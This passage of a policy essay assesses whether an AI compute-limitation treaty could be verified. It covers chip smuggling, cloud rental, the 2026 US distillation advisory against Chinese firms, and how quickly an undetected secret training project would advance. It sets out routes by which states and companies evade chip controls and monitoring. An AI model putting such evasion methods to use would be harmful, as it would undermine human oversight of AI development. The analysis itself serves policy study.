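| | Biological plant | Warship | Large data centre (10,000+ chips) | Small cluster (under 1,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
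| Can outsiders find it? | They see a building | Yes | Usually, unless concealed | Rarely |
| Can they recognise it? | Seldom | Yes | Usually, from its cooling and power supply | No |
| Can they measure what the treaty limits? | No; the BWC limits purpose | Length and beam, but not weight | Capacity roughly, but not use | No |
| Lawful equivalent | Vaccine plant or brewery | Few, such as convertible liners | Commercial data centre | Ordinary server room |
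| Is there a supply bottleneck? | Weak | Shipyards, under national control | Strong for new chips | Strong for new chips, weak for old ones |
| What could inspectors check inside? | Stocks, records and staff | Weight, in dock | Chips, power and logs | Chips and logs |

A large data centre is easier to find than a germ weapons plant and about as hard to overlook as a battleship under construction. But seeing a battleship or a data centre does not reveal whether it complies with a limit. British officials could see the *Scharnhorst* and still not know its true weight. Similarly, an analyst could estimate a data centre's power supply from a satellite photograph, but could not tell whether its chips had been used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model.

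Premise 4 is therefore false for a cluster of 100,000 chips and probably false for 10,000, unless the rival has gone to great lengths to conceal it. It looks true for clusters below about 1,000, and for experiments on better training methods, which may need even fewer chips. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls to a third each year, a project that satellites can find today because it needs 100,000 chips would need only 10,000 in about two years. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Parshall assumes that such a regime would slow the improvement in methods to 50% a year, in which case the same tenfold drop would take nearly six years. But the research ban would also be the hardest part of the draft to verify.

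All these estimates are models, and nobody has tested them against a determined state. Governments could start testing them before agreeing on any limits. An international group of seismologists spent two decades developing and testing methods to detect nuclear explosions, and the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted many of those methods. Daley proposes similar trials for AI, in short cycles because twenty years would be far too slow.

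## Evidence from today's AI controls and the pace of progress

No AI limitation treaty exists, so the closest evidence of compliance is how Chinese companies and their suppliers have got around American restrictions on chips and models. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In late 2023, analysts still thought smuggling was fairly small-scale. By the summer of 2024, reporters had counted more than 70 dealers selling banned chips in China.

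### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or overstated claims, and then scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are close enough to lend each other some support. But the detection rate in the first method draws on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. Estimates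 by two other groups fall within Epoch's range, but all three groups rely partly on the same 2024 model of the dealers' market, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

The larger of the two cases involves the server maker Super Micro Computer. American authorities arrested its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two colleagues on 19 March 2026. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, forging documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. If the allegation about dummy equipment is true, treaty inspectors would have to do more than count boxes in a data centre and check that the chips were real and working.

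Evasion has been harder to hide in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. UN inspectors in Iraq uncovered the germ weapons programme in much the same way, by asking what had happened to imports that nobody could account for.

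Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal when Carnegie wrote in May 2026, because American rules barred the direct export of the best chips to China but let operators in permitted countries buy them and rent out access (TechSpot). A Biden-era rule would have closed this gap, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

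*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the rented total at about 670,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all the compute available to China, including smuggled and rented chips, at about 2.7 million. Combined with Epoch's figures, these estimates suggest that about half of China's available compute was smuggled or rented. The estimates use different methods, so the fraction is rough.

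Rented chips would be a smaller problem for a treaty than smuggled ones, because the foreign operator knows where they are and can record how customers use them. Smuggled chips would complicate a treaty from the start, because a register of chips would require Chinese companies to declare hardware whose purchase might expose their suppliers to prosecution. Negotiators might have to offer an amnesty to get an honest count.

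### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies' advisory, says the six have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and got round regional bans through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

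Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt for free. These errors do not refute the main charge. They resemble the errors in American claims about Soviet germ weapons in the 1980s, which were right about the programme but wrong about many details.

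China rejected the charge the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). She also said that China's progress came from self-reliance, but admitted she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). In July the Chinese commerce ministry had in turn accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

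It would be hard to deny outright that distillation takes place, because Chinese researchers have described it in their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a report carried by AsiaOne. In one paper, a university team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. Government documents encouraged distillation in general but did not tell companies to use American models. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended the technique as standard. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete.

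Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

### What evading one side's rules can show

None of this breached an agreement. The United States wrote the chip controls for its own benefit, and China never accepted them. Epoch notes that reselling the chips is legal in China. Distillation itself is not illegal either, and the advisory mainly alleges that Chinese companies broke private American firms' terms of use. Even Versailles, the weakest of the historical cases as evidence about voluntary agreements, was a treaty that Germany had signed.

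Dodge and Hochberg nonetheless treat the leaks in today's controls as proof that no one could enforce an AI agreement. The leaks show that supply chains offer many ways to evade a rule, that Chinese companies will use them, and that the Chinese government won't stop them just to help the United States. But under a treaty, the Chinese government would have promised to help enforce the limit, and we can't judge from controls designed to hold China back whether it would keep that promise.

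One episode suggests that Beijing can restrain its companies' chip purchases when it wants to. In July 2025, Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. China then imposed its own restrictions on importing the chip. Stopping official imports is much easier than stopping smugglers, so this is modest evidence of control and no evidence of good faith.

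### China's record and its local officials

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the fullest case that China would not keep an AI agreement. Its author, McGuire, led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. At the only formal US–China AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington contributed to Soviet decline.

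This is good evidence that China would be reluctant to sign. It is less clear evidence that China would cheat, since a government that regards arms control as a trap might refuse to sign, or might sign only what it was willing to follow. McGuire also calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments poor but gives no example. The one relevant agreement McGuire describes is a 2024 understanding between China and the United States that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. It is little help in predicting whether China would comply with a limit that required it to give up something it wanted, because nobody has a good way of checking compliance and neither country seems to have wanted to let AI make that decision.

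McGuire proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. McGuire argues that China would then want limits on American AI, and would comply because it feared that superior American models would help Washington detect cheating. This is hard to reconcile with McGuire's claim that any agreement made today would be impossible to verify. Better models might help analysts search records and satellite images, but they would not get inspectors into a closed laboratory. A wider gap would also increase what China could gain by cheating.

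Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to block their enforcement at home. Another of their examples is a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The espionage shows hostility and skill, but governments spy on each other while keeping arms treaties, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades.

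Even sincere leaders in Beijing might fail to control everyone below them. China depends heavily on local governments to enforce national rules, and it rewards local officials for growth and investment. During the national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. That changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. A province that had attracted a leading AI company might protect it in the same way.

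Foreign governments would find it hard to tell such a case from cheating ordered by Beijing. They might punish the leadership for something it had not known about, or accept a false excuse. China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful precedent, because international inspectors visit some of its plants alongside capable national regulators. But the national regulators answer to the Party, so they could check companies much better than the state.

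China's interest in complying could also change. China now depends on foreign chips, and McGuire expects it to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. The threat of losing access to those chips therefore gives China some reason to comply. If Chinese factories catch up, that threat will weaken, perhaps while an agreement is in force.

### How the United States looks from Beijing

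Chinese officials considering an agreement would have reason to doubt that Washington would keep it. The United States left the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, and it rejected the draft inspection protocol for the BWC. In 2018 it also left the nuclear agreement with Iran, to which China was a party, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. These were mostly open exits, so they suggest a danger of withdrawal more than of secret breach, but withdrawal would still be a problem for a country that had held back its own AI in the meantime.

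Dodge and Hochberg are probably right that the rule of law would make secret cheating harder in the United States than in China. But American institutions do much less to protect an agreement from a new president who dislikes it. The chip rules have changed repeatedly since 2022, sometimes within months.

Beijing also sees American intelligence work as an attack. In August 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called the United States "the world's biggest hacking and surveillance empire" and accused the National Security Agency of infiltrating China's National Time Service Center, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). He was replying to American hacking charges, so the statement is partly propaganda. But most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement rely heavily on national intelligence, including cyber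 operations, which Chinese officials might well regard as preparation for sabotage.

McGuire's essay would not reassure the Chinese strategists either. McGuire, a former American official, proposes increasing the American lead as far as possible and then negotiating from strength, which is roughly what they say arms control is for.

### Cheating with little hardware

A limit on chips would do least against methods that need few of them. The university team's distillation project gives a sense of how few. The compute needed for training is roughly:

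6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The Alibaba model had 72 billion parameters. If each of the 10,750 examples was 5,000 tokens long, a generous guess, one pass through them took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than 1/400 of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered, could complete that pass in under half an hour.

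That comparison makes distillation look more powerful than it is, because Alibaba had already trained the base model, which took many thousands of times as much compute as the distillation did. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy. If an agreement froze the best American models, a Chinese company could use distillation to narrow the gap, but it would need another method to get ahead.

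The honest party can also defend itself against distillation without inspecting anyone, because distillers send their requests to its own companies. The American agencies advise those companies to look for accounts that use far more than a normal subscriber would, and to give suspected distillers worse answers. These defences have not stopped distillation so far.

Algorithmic advances are the more serious gap. According to the estimate behind the MIRI draft, better methods would triple each year what a secret project could do with a fixed stock of chips. These advances don't require a stronger model, and a rival cannot see them from outside. However, the project would need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run.

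### What a delay in detection is worth

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a secret project kept that pace, its growth would be:

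2^(months undetected ÷ 3.6)

The table also shows two slower paces, for a project that secrecy holds back.

| Time undetected | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 24 months | about 100 times | 11 times | 4 times |

The best public models in November 2026 had a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At the open pace, six months of undetected work would raise that to about 86 hours, or two working weeks. A year would bring it to nearly seven working weeks, and two years to well over a working year.

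By contrast, about eighteen years passed between the Soviet decision to expand the germ weapons programme and Pasechnik's defection, and the programme produced little of military value in that time. Over eighteen years, the METR formula gives sixty doublings, or growth by a factor of about a billion billion. That number is not believable, but it shows why the Soviet timescale is no guide to how quickly monitors would have to find a secret AI project.

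The size of the lead also depends on who cheats. Suppose both countries agree to stop when China is eight months behind, which is McGuire's estimate of the gap, but China secretly continues at the open pace. It would still be behind after six months. After a year it would be four months ahead, with a time horizon about twice the American one, and after two years about 22 times. If the United States continued instead, it would be twenty months ahead after a year, with a time horizon 47 times China's. On these assumptions, China has more to fear from a year of undetected American cheating than the United States has from a year of undetected Chinese cheating.

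A secret project would probably not progress as fast as open development, mainly because the open pace depends on ever more hardware. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Better methods add a threefold annual gain, so effective computing power grows about 7.5 times a year. A project with a fixed stock of chips would have only the threefold gain, or 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons depend on effective computing power, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 6.6.

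AI companies now also use their own models to speed up research, which takes many chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI assistance alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Without that assistance, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 6 months. If a project also lost the growth in hardware, its doubling time would be about 11 months, though the two effects overlap and the project would probably keep some AI assistance.

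Secrecy would slow the work in other ways, since a hidden project could hire fewer people and its teams might be unable to discuss their results. But the project could still read foreign laboratories' published research, and perhaps steal their unpublished work. Anthropic made METR redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Every advanced laboratory would have the same worry about treaty inspections.

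The 3.6-month doubling time also warrants caution. *METR Time Horizons* argued that a similar pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. Over two years, however, a 10% change in either direction would turn 100-fold growth into about 67-fold or 170-fold growth.

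A larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google, counting only tasks that models completed 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If Naam is right, a large gain on METR's tasks would help a secret laboratory much less than it suggests. A model owner's power also doesn't grow in proportion to how long the model can work.

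Existing controls give some idea of how long detection takes. The Super Micro arrests came one to just over two years after the alleged scheme began. The agencies published their detailed accusations of distillation almost two years after the date they gave for its start, although American companies had complained earlier. Both activities crossed borders and left records with foreign firms, but a project inside China using chips it already owned might not. If a secret project advanced at the open pace, monitors that slow would find it after its time horizon had grown 10 to 100 times. At the slowest pace in the table, the horizon would have grown only two to four times, and the other parties might still have time to respond.
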